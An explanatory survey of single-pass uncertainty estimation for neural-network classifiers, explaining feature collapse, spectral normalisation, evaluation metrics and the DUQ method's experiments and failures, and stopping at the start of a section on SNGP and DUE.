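# Uncertainty estimates from a single forward pass: DUQ, DUE, DDU and normalising-flow posterior networks compared

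## What single-pass methods estimate and how they are tested

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of the classes in its training data. Uncertainty estimation adds a score for how much a user should trust the prediction. The score matters because an ordinary classifier always picks one of its classes, however strange the input. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network for telling cats from dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network's probabilities for cat and dog still add up to one, and they may not show that both answers are wrong.

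Older methods obtain such a score by running several networks on each input, or one network several times. Each run is called a forward pass. Single-pass methods get both the prediction and the score from one pass through the main part of the network. Early examples appeared by 2017, but the six main ones, DUQ, SNGP, DUE, DDU, PostNet and NatPN, date from 2020 onwards. Researchers also call single-pass methods deterministic uncertainty methods, because they treat the network's weights as fixed numbers instead of sampling them at random.

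### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The DUQ paper, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of an image of a 3 that resembles an 8. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. It should be high for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is one that does not come from the training distribution.

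Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), who introduced DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, point out that the difference matters in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Labelling an unfamiliar input is useful, but labelling an ambiguous digit will teach the model little. A score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty will waste part of the labelling budget on ambiguous examples.

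Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its input features. For example, the uncertainty from blur in a camera image is irreducible for a system with one camera, but a designer could reduce it by adding a second sensor.

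### Why softmax probabilities fall short

A standard classifier ends in a softmax. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit f_k, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Two simple uncertainty scores can be computed from these probabilities. The confidence is the largest p_k. The softmax entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. Softmax entropy responds to ambiguity. If the training data contain many similar images, half labelled 3 and half labelled 8, the training loss pushes the two probabilities towards one half each. The loss does not push the probabilities towards equality in this way for inputs unlike the training data.

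Far from the training data, a classifier's confidence can be much worse than arbitrary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it tends towards 1 there for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is an affine function, Vx + a, inside each. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, the point αx therefore eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Each logit then equals α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every direction of x, one class's logit exceeds the others by a margin that keeps growing with α. Scaling logits of 2 and 1 up to 20 and 10, for example, raises the leading class's probability from 73% to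 99.995%. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only means that α must be larger before confidence approaches 1.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires an unbounded input space and pixel values have limits. But experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that networks can still be overconfident on images. They trained a ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers that belong to none of those classes. They also scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

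In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the journal version of the SNGP work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the output layer. A logit is an inner product between the features and a class's weight vector, so confidence depends on a point's distance from the decision boundaries and not on its distance from the training data.

### Several passes: deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

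Mukhoti and colleagues trained five softmax models on the same data and found that the entropy for the same OOD input could be low in one model and high in another. This variation makes the entropy of a single model unreliable, but deep ensembles use the disagreement between models to estimate uncertainty.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of M networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Researchers had long used ensembles to raise accuracy; *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) examined their uncertainty estimates and compared them with those of approximate Bayesian methods. An ensemble needs M times the training, memory and computation of a single network. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found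 that five gave most of the benefit, so comparisons usually use five.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting, and users normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. To make a prediction, the user leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units set to zero, and averages the results. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every prediction takes many passes. The networks that dropout produces also resemble one another closely. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far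 from the training data and generally does worse than deep ensembles under distribution shift.

With several predictions for the same input, a standard identity separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Write Y for the label, x for the input, D for the training data and ω for the weights, which vary between members or passes:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E_ω H[Y | x, ω]

The left side is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The last term is the expected entropy, which is the average of the members' own entropies and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them is the mutual information between label and weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from disagreement between members. Suppose two members each give two classes 50% and 50%. The averaged prediction and each member's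 prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one member instead gives 99% to the first class and the other gives 99% to the second, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

One criticism of the split, which Gillis and Trappenberg review, is that mutual information stays small when the members disagree without being sure. For example, predictions of 60/40 and 40/60 favour different classes, but their mutual information is only about 0.03 bits. The formula also doesn't help if the members share a fault. Liu and colleagues note that if all the members make overconfident predictions far from the data, the ensemble will too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with the "two moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane.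 Their deep ensemble was uncertain along the boundary between the crescents but certain everywhere else, including in regions without data.

A single network with fixed weights makes only one prediction for each input, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. Its predictive entropy equals its expected entropy, so its mutual information is zero for every input. Single-pass methods instead estimate epistemic uncertainty from the input's position relative to the training data.

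### A feature extractor and an uncertainty head

Single-pass methods share a two-part design. A feature extractor h, which is the network without its output layer, maps the input x to a vector h(x) in a feature space. An uncertainty head then computes the score from h(x). The methods differ most visibly in the head:

- DUQ measures the distance from h(x) to the nearest class centroid, a reference point for each class.
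- SNGP and DUE put a Gaussian process there, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training points.
- DDU fits a simple probability density to the features of the training data and reads off its value at h(x).
- PostNet and NatPN use normalising flows, flexible trainable densities, to set the parameters of a Bayesian posterior.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for building a head around distance. They ask which prediction minimises the expected loss in the worst case, if the training data fix the label probabilities inside the training domain and nothing at all fixes them outside it. For a broad family of losses the answer is a mixture:

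p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x inside) + p_uniform(y) · P(x outside)

The model should give its learned prediction inside the domain, spread its probability evenly over the classes outside it, and blend the two in between. To do so, it needs to estimate whether x lies inside the domain, and distance from the training data is a natural basis for that estimate. The derivation assumes the worst possible labels outside the domain. Liu and colleagues concede that this is sometimes too pessimistic. For example, if a classifier with a "truck" class is given a pickup truck, a prediction far from uniform still makes sense.

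### Feature collapse

Each of these heads receives only h(x), not x. If the extractor maps an OOD input to nearly the same features as ordinary inputs, the head must give it nearly the same score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse, and ordinary classification training can produce it.

Their illustration has two input features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a small chance of a flip. The best possible classifier uses only the sign of x₁, so an extractor that discards x₂ loses no accuracy. The input (1, 1000) is unlike any training point, because its second coordinate lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But an extractor that keeps only x₁ gives it the same features as (1, 0), an ordinary point, so a centroid, Gaussian process or density applied to those features cannot distinguish the two.

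The data alone don't determine whether a detector should flag (1, 1000). Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that a wildly abnormal x₂ deserves attention if x₁ and x₂ are medical measurements, but it is correct to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing the extractor to keep x₂ can also make classification harder, because the network must then represent variation irrelevant to the label, so any remedy for collapse can reduce accuracy.

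Collapse also occurs in image networks. Mukhoti and colleagues trained two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, on handwritten digits and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The feature densities of the clothing pictures overlapped with those of the digits.

### Keeping distances: the bi-Lipschitz constraint

The usual remedy ties distances in feature space to distances in input space. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires two constants, L₁ and L₂, with 0 < L₁ < L₂, such that for all inputs x and x′

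L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs. The right-hand limit keeps the extractor smooth, so that small changes to an input cannot move its features far. Smoothness alone does nothing against collapse, since a function that sends every input to the same point satisfies any upper limit. The left-hand limit rules collapse out. The extractor that keeps only x₁ breaks it, because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1000 apart as inputs and zero apart as features.

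Liu and colleagues want the distance d to reflect meaningful differences between inputs, such as differences in meaning between sentences. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that the common technique uses Euclidean distance. For images, this means comparing pixel values, so a slight shift of the camera can produce a larger distance than a change of object.

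Most methods impose the constraint with one of two techniques. DUQ uses a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that pushes the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input towards a target. SNGP, DUE and DDU use spectral normalisation.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Spectral normalisation sets a limit c on this norm and checks the weights at every training step. In Liu and colleagues' version, the program replaces W with (c/σ)W only if the estimated norm σ exceeds c. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has spectral norm 3. With c = 0.9, the program multiplies both entries by 0.3, giving 0.9 and 0.15.

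Computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so implementations estimate the largest one by power iteration. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the procedure. Start from a random vector u and repeat:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

The estimate of the norm is uᵀWv. Each round multiplies the component along the most-stretched direction by more than any other component, so u and v turn towards that direction. For the matrix above and a start at u = (0.6, 0.8), the estimate is 2.93 after one round and 2.9999 after two. The weights change little between training steps, so the program can keep u from one step to the next, and one round per step was enough in the paper's experiments. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so the norm of the normalised matrix can slightly exceed the limit. In this example, it is 0.92 after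 one round instead of 0.9.

### What a residual block guarantees

Spectral normalisation supplies only an upper limit, and the lower limit comes from the architecture. Each residual block in a ResNet adds a learned correction g(x) to its input x, giving F(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant c < 1, meaning that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y. If g is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, this holds when the matrix has spectral norm at most c, because a ReLU never increases distances.

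The difference between two outputs is

F(x) − F(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

By the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖x − y‖ + c‖x − y‖. By the reverse triangle inequality, the step used in the proof in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), its length is at least ‖x − y‖ − c‖x − y‖. Together:

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

The correction is always shorter than the original difference, so it can cancel only part of that difference. At c = 1 the lower limit falls to zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

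The limits of successive blocks multiply. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the limits for L blocks as (1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and the upper limit is 1.5¹⁰, about 58. An OOD input 100 units from a training point could therefore end up 0.1 units from it in feature space, while two ordinary neighbours one unit apart could end up 58 units apart. These are worst cases, and a trained network need not come near either. But the theorem rules out only exact collapse, and with these numbers it allows near-collapse. A smaller c tightens the limits, and c = 0.1 gives 0.35 and 2.6 over ten blocks. But it also pushes each block towards copying its input, which reduces the network's expressive power. Liu and colleagues tune the limit on the spectral norm using validation data and aim to preserve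 distance approximately.

The theorem's derivation also assumes that input and output have the same dimension, because it adds x to g(x). *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) stresses this condition. Real extractors don't meet it, because they compress images into much shorter feature vectors. A linear map into fewer dimensions must send some non-zero differences to zero, so no positive L₁ exists. The same paper argues for a weaker form of preservation, restricted to an image's low-frequency content, meaning its coarse structure.

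The other gap concerns convolutions, which slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image. Many implementations reshape the kernel into a matrix and normalise that. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) explains that the relevant norm is that of the complete image-to-image map, a different and much larger matrix. Whether the constraint helps in practice therefore has to be tested.

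### Three tests and four metrics

Researchers put uncertainty scores to three different tests, and success at one implies little about the others.

OOD detection tests whether the uncertainty score is higher for inputs from another dataset than for test inputs from the original one. The OOD inputs have no correct label among the model's classes, so accuracy can't be measured on them. The main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen test input from the original dataset; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two OOD inputs have uncertainties 0.9 and 0.4, and two original test inputs have 0.5 and 0.1. The OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

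AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, computed from the same ranking. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. In the example, the inputs are ranked OOD, ordinary, OOD, ordinary from the top. Precision is 1 at the first OOD input and 2/3 at the second. Their average, 0.83, is the usual stepwise estimate of the area. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs. With three copies of each ordinary input, AUROC remains 0.75, but precision at the second OOD input drops to 2/5 and AUC-PR to 0.70. Two AUC-PR figures are comparable only if the test sets have the same proportion of OOD inputs and the papers treat the same class as positive.

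Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.1. If another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over both bins is 0.05. Some papers report ECE as a percentage, so this would appear as 5. Ovadia and colleagues warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a useless model can score perfectly. For example, a model that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 for every input has an ECE of zero.

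The Brier score avoids that problem by rewarding informative predictions as well as calibrated ones. It is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and lower is better. For a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if the first class is true and 1.14 if the second is. The score rewards informative predictions because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model achieves the best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. Conventions vary here too, and Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which turns 0.14 into 0.047.

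Correctness ranking, the remaining test, measures how well the score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The metrics are AUROC, this time with wrong predictions as the positive cases, and the relative area under the lift curve. Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, meaning how well uncertainty tracks the model's performance, but ECE measures a different property. If ten predictions all have confidence 0.8 and eight are right, the ECE is zero, but the ranking is no better than guessing because every prediction has the same score. If the eight right predictions instead have confidence 0.6 and the two wrong ones 0.5, the ranking is perfect but the ECE is 0.42.

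Several single-pass methods produce scores that are distances or densities. These scores can rank inputs, but they are not probabilities, so ECE does not apply to them. OOD detection is also separable from the other tests. Postels and colleagues observe that a detector can do well at it without taking the classifier into account at all. For example, a score that flags every foggy photograph may detect fog very well but predict errors poorly, if the classifier is accurate on foggy photographs.

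### The standard datasets

Most published comparisons use models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. For OOD detection, a common choice is to train on CIFAR-10 and test against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that look quite different. CIFAR-100 is a harder OOD set for a CIFAR-10 model because its pictures have the same style and some of its classes are closely related to CIFAR-10 classes.

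CIFAR-10-C is the standard test set for distribution shift in which the images change but the classes stay the same. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at 5 levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions. Because the original labels still apply, researchers can measure accuracy, ECE, Brier score and correctness ranking as the images get worse. Set-ups differ between studies; Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption, giving 80 versions.

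Results for plain softmax scores suggest how much such details matter. With CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the OOD set, Hein and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.850 from the confidence of a ResNet with 8.9% test error. Mukhoti and colleagues obtained a mean AUROC of 0.944 over 25 runs from the softmax entropy of a larger network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with 4.0% test error. The two results differ by 0.094, although neither used a special uncertainty method. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the larger network reached 0.894.

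## DUQ: distance to class centroids

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax with distances to class centroids, each near the features of its class's training examples. The network predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to it as the uncertainty score. An input far from every centroid fits none of the classes, and a softmax cannot represent this case.

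### The kernel

For an input x, the feature extractor computes a vector h(x). DUQ multiplies this vector by a separate trainable matrix W_c for each class c, which gives a vector of length n, and compares the result with the class's centroid e_c:

K_c(x) = exp( −(1/n) ‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2σ²) )

This function is a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It equals 1 when the transformed features coincide with the centroid and falls towards 0 as they move away. The factor 1/n averages the squared distance over the n coordinates, and the length scale σ sets how fast the kernel falls. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in both their image experiments, so 2σ² is 0.02. A mean squared distance of 0.005 gives exp(−0.25), or 0.78, while a mean squared distance of 0.05 gives exp(−2.5), or 0.08, even though the second point is only about three times as far from the centroid as the first.

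DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its measure of certainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) writes the uncertainty as 1 − max_c K_c(x). If no other centroid is nearer, this gives 0.22 and 0.92 for the two points above.

The class matrices are meant to reduce feature collapse by letting each class ignore different features. Suppose colour helps to recognise frogs but not cars. If all classes shared one output space, the extractor would have to discard the colour of cars to map red and blue cars to the same centroid. With separate matrices, the car matrix can drop colour while h(x) keeps it.

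### The loss and the centroid updates

The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the binary cross-entropies:

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose an input has kernel values of 0.78, 0.08 and 0.01 for three classes. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.34. If the second is correct, the loss is 2.53 + 1.51 + 0.01 = 4.05. Training therefore pulls an example's features towards the correct centroid and pushes them away from the others.

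RBF networks are older than DUQ. LeCun and colleagues used kernel distances as the output of a convolutional network in 1998, but researchers soon preferred the softmax because RBF networks were hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this difficulty to saturating gradients and unstable centroids.

Gradients saturate because the kernel is almost flat far from its centroid. At a mean squared distance of 0.5, K_c is exp(−25), about 10⁻¹¹, and moving the features slightly hardly changes it. A loss built on K_c itself would give the network almost no signal to bring the example closer. The logarithm in the cross-entropy undoes the exponential. The term −log K_c is the mean squared distance divided by 0.02, so its slope with respect to that distance is constant.

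To stabilise the centroids, DUQ does not train them by gradient descent. It computes them as running averages, a technique from earlier work on learning discrete codes. After each mini-batch, the small group of examples in one training step, the program updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c for each class:

N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) · (number of class-c examples in the batch)

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c h(x) over those examples)

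e_c = m_c / N_c

The momentum γ usually lies between 0.99 and 0.999, so a single unusual batch has little effect on a centroid. Suppose that one coordinate of a centroid is 0.50, the running count is 10, and a new batch contains ten examples of the class with an average of 0.90. The coordinate moves to 0.504 with γ = 0.99, and to 0.5004 with γ = 0.999, the value used in the image experiments.

The remaining instability came from the loss, which rewards large distances from the wrong centroids, so the centroids drifted further apart with every batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stopped the drift by penalising large network weights.

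With these changes, an RBF network can match a softmax network's accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, both reached 92.4% over five runs. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and the softmax network 94.1%. Both DUQ figures are for training without the gradient penalty described below.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity get the same score

DUQ returns a single number, which doesn't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Take two classes whose matrices are identical and whose centroids are a mean squared distance of 0.2 apart. A point midway between them is at a mean squared distance of 0.05 from each, because halving the distance quarters its square, and both kernel values are 0.08. The point could be a digit that resembles a 3 and an 8 equally. An unfamiliar object whose features lie at a mean squared distance of 0.05 from one centroid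 and much further from all the others also has a largest kernel value of 0.08. Mukhoti and colleagues describe this problem, noting that an ambiguous point between two centroids seems far from both because the kernel decays exponentially.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the network can represent ambiguity by placing two centroids close together. If people label an input as each of two classes half the time, its expected loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, meaning a mean squared distance of 0.014 from each centroid. This is possible only if the mean squared distance between the centroids is at most about 0.055. In a test with two overlapping clouds of points, DUQ did learn higher uncertainty in the overlap. But even when the centroids are close enough, the ambiguous input scores 0.5, the same as an unfamiliar input at a distance of 0.014 from a single centroid. The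 DUQ paper leaves a formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty to future work.

The mixture may be harmless for a user who only wants to reject doubtful predictions, since both kinds of input should be rejected, but it remains a problem for active learning.

### The gradient penalty

The loss determines where the training examples go in feature space, but it doesn't determine where other inputs go. To keep the network sensitive to changes in its input, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the loss:

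λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1 )²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the sum of the kernel values changes when each input value, such as a pixel, changes slightly. The penalty is zero when this gradient has length 1 and grows as the length moves above or below 1. The weight λ scales the penalty relative to the classification loss.

A one-sided penalty, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1), penalises only gradients whose squared length exceeds 1. If the squared length is 0.2, the two-sided penalty is 0.64λ and the one-sided penalty is zero. The one-sided version therefore enforces only smoothness, which does not rule out feature collapse.

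Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the penalty options on the two-moons data, using 1,000 training points and a small network. Without a penalty, DUQ assigned high certainty to regions far from the data. The one-sided penalty brought no improvement, and areas of high certainty still extended beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high on the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. These plots required a length scale between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy was the same for other values.

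It is unclear why the two-sided penalty works, and the paper describes its own explanation as speculative. A minimum gradient length is meant to stop the network from becoming locally constant. But the sum of the kernel values is a single number, so its gradient at any input points in a single direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the penalty has no effect on sensitivity in any direction at right angles to that gradient. The earlier extractor that keeps x₁ and discards x₂ can therefore satisfy the penalty with a gradient of length 1 along x₁. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and rely on experiments to support the penalty.

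The penalty also competes with the classification loss. That loss is lowest when an example's transformed features coincide with the correct centroid and lie far from the others. But the kernel is flat at its peak, so the gradient there is close to zero and the penalty is close to λ.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the summed kernel values as the target empirically. They also tried penalising the gradients of h(x) itself, which seems more natural because the aim is to prevent collapse in h(x). Computing the gradients of all its many outputs takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the penalty from random combinations of the outputs. This could work on the two moons, but the results were inconsistent, and poor on larger datasets. A reversible extractor, which cannot lose information, also succeeded on the two moons, but they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from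 it on images. They took this as a sign that reducing the dimension of the input is an important part of why such networks work.

### The original experiments

The first image experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for training and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the OOD data. The extractor had three convolutional layers, and the ensemble used for comparison had the same architecture with a softmax output. At test time, all networks normalised their internal activations with statistics from FashionMNIST. Using statistics from each test batch would have made the task artificially easy, because a batch of only digits would have stood out as a whole.

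The second experiment used a ResNet-18 as the extractor, CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the OOD data. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two test sets in each experiment.

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST, three-layer network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 (λ = 0.05) | 0.927 (λ = 0.5) |
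| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

On the clothing pictures, DUQ beat the ensemble's AUROC by 0.094, and almost all of the advantage came from the kernel output. The penalty added only 0.007, about as much as the standard deviation between runs, and a heavy penalty (λ = 1) reduced AUROC to 0.934. A method based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images, scored 0.994, but these models take more compute to train.

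The pattern was reversed on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than a plain softmax network, so distance to a centroid was not enough by itself. The penalty raised AUROC by 0.066. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 classes vary so much internally that training pushes the network harder to collapse different images onto the same centroid. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, while the ensemble reached 95.2%.

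DUQ's 0.927 and the ensemble's 0.933 are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.008. Larger ensembles did slightly better, with 0.941 for ten networks. DUQ's advantage over a single softmax network did not hold in a later test by Mukhoti and colleagues, where DUQ with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 scored 0.937, slightly below their softmax baseline. DUQ also left room for improvement in separating the two datasets. Most CIFAR-10 images had kernel values close to 1, but the SVHN values were spread evenly over the whole range, so some images of house numbers were still close to a centroid.

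In another test, closer to practical use, Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the two test sets, rejected the most uncertain inputs and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. A good uncertainty score for this test is therefore high for both OOD images and misclassified ordinary images. On the clothing and digits, DUQ outperformed the ensemble, even though the ensemble's accuracy on clothing was 1.2 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two methods performed about equally.

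### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight, λ, is hard to set. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, which they hold back from training. This worked for the length scale, which van Amersfoort and colleagues chose with the penalty switched off. But accuracy tends to fall as λ rises, so this method would favour little or no penalty. Choosing λ by AUROC on the OOD test set would be unfair, since developers don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs a system will meet.

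For FashionMNIST, the DUQ paper used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters, to choose the λ that best separated clothing from letters, and then tested on digits. The best value was 0.05 for both letters and digits, but this is weak support for the procedure because the letters hardly distinguished between the settings. AUROC on NotMNIST was 0.946 for both λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, and choosing 0.5 would have lowered AUROC on digits from 0.955 to 0.932.

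For CIFAR-10, they chose λ without OOD data. They set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images and selected λ by the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on these images. They report that values chosen this way also gave strong OOD detection. They generally prefer this approach because many applications have no suitable OOD dataset, such as medical imaging, where a scan may show a new type of disease.

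The criterion used to choose DUQ's settings can determine whether it has a penalty at all. Postels and colleagues used validation loss. For a small network on MNIST, the best penalty weight in a grid of values up to 0.5 was zero.

### Failures on larger tasks

DUQ's original image experiments all had ten classes. Later researchers struggled to train it on more, and they disagree about the reason.

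Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, or on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to centroids becoming noisy when there are many classes with few examples each. The batch sizes support this explanation, since a batch of 128 images contains about 13 examples of each class in CIFAR-10 but only one or two in CIFAR-100, so each centroid update uses very little data.

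Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison and report that its one-against-all loss did not converge. With 100 classes, 99 terms of that loss push each example away from the other centroids and one pulls it towards its own class's centroid. They do not say whether this imbalance caused the failure to converge.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) give a third diagnosis in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, which introduces a rival single-pass method called NUQ. They could not train DUQ with a ResNet-50 to reasonable quality on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which Mukhoti and colleagues also describe as faster and more stable in training. The penalty is slow because each training step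 must differentiate through a gradient. This made an epoch nearly four times as long in the original CIFAR-10 experiment.

Even with the replacement, DUQ was not easy to train because the length scale, centroid momentum and learning rate had to be balanced, so Kotelevskii and colleagues first trained it with a pretrained feature extractor. After careful tuning, they also trained the whole network end to end. The table shows AUROC for both versions; the CIFAR-100 figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs.

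| Training data | OOD data | Pretrained extractor | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.836 ± 0.040 | 0.887 ± 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.872 ± 0.021 | 0.908 ± 0.067 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth (smoothed noise) | 0.838 ± 0.114 | 0.911 ± 0.084 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic versions of ImageNet classes) | 0.574 | 0.733 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (classes absent from ImageNet) | 0.673 | 0.714 |

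End-to-end training gave the higher mean in every row. But in all three CIFAR-100 rows the gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the end-to-end runs, so any single run's result depends heavily on chance. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that DDU and their own method were more stable to train and gave better final results.

Their repair removed the penalty but kept the centroids and the loss, which suggests that the penalty was at least part of the problem. Other explanations remain possible because they also tuned several settings, including the centroid momentum, and much of the instability remained. The repair also limits the choice of architecture, because spectral normalisation needs residual connections to provide the lower distance limit, whereas a gradient penalty can be applied to any architecture.

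Memory is a separate obstacle. Mucsányi and colleagues tested nineteen uncertainty methods and ran all of them except DUQ on ImageNet. They tested DUQ only on CIFAR-10, citing memory and stability. The class matrices are a likely source of the memory problem, because DUQ needs one for each class. In the original CIFAR-10 model, each matrix had 512 by 512 entries, for a total of 2.6 million weights across ten classes. Matrices of the same size for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have 262 million weights.

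## SNGP and DUE: a Gaussian process as the output layer

SNGP and DUE replace DUQ's centroids with a Gaussian process. For classification, both pass the model's outputs through an ordinary softmax, so neither needs DUQ's one-against-all loss. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, and the two methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### Why the variance returns to the prior

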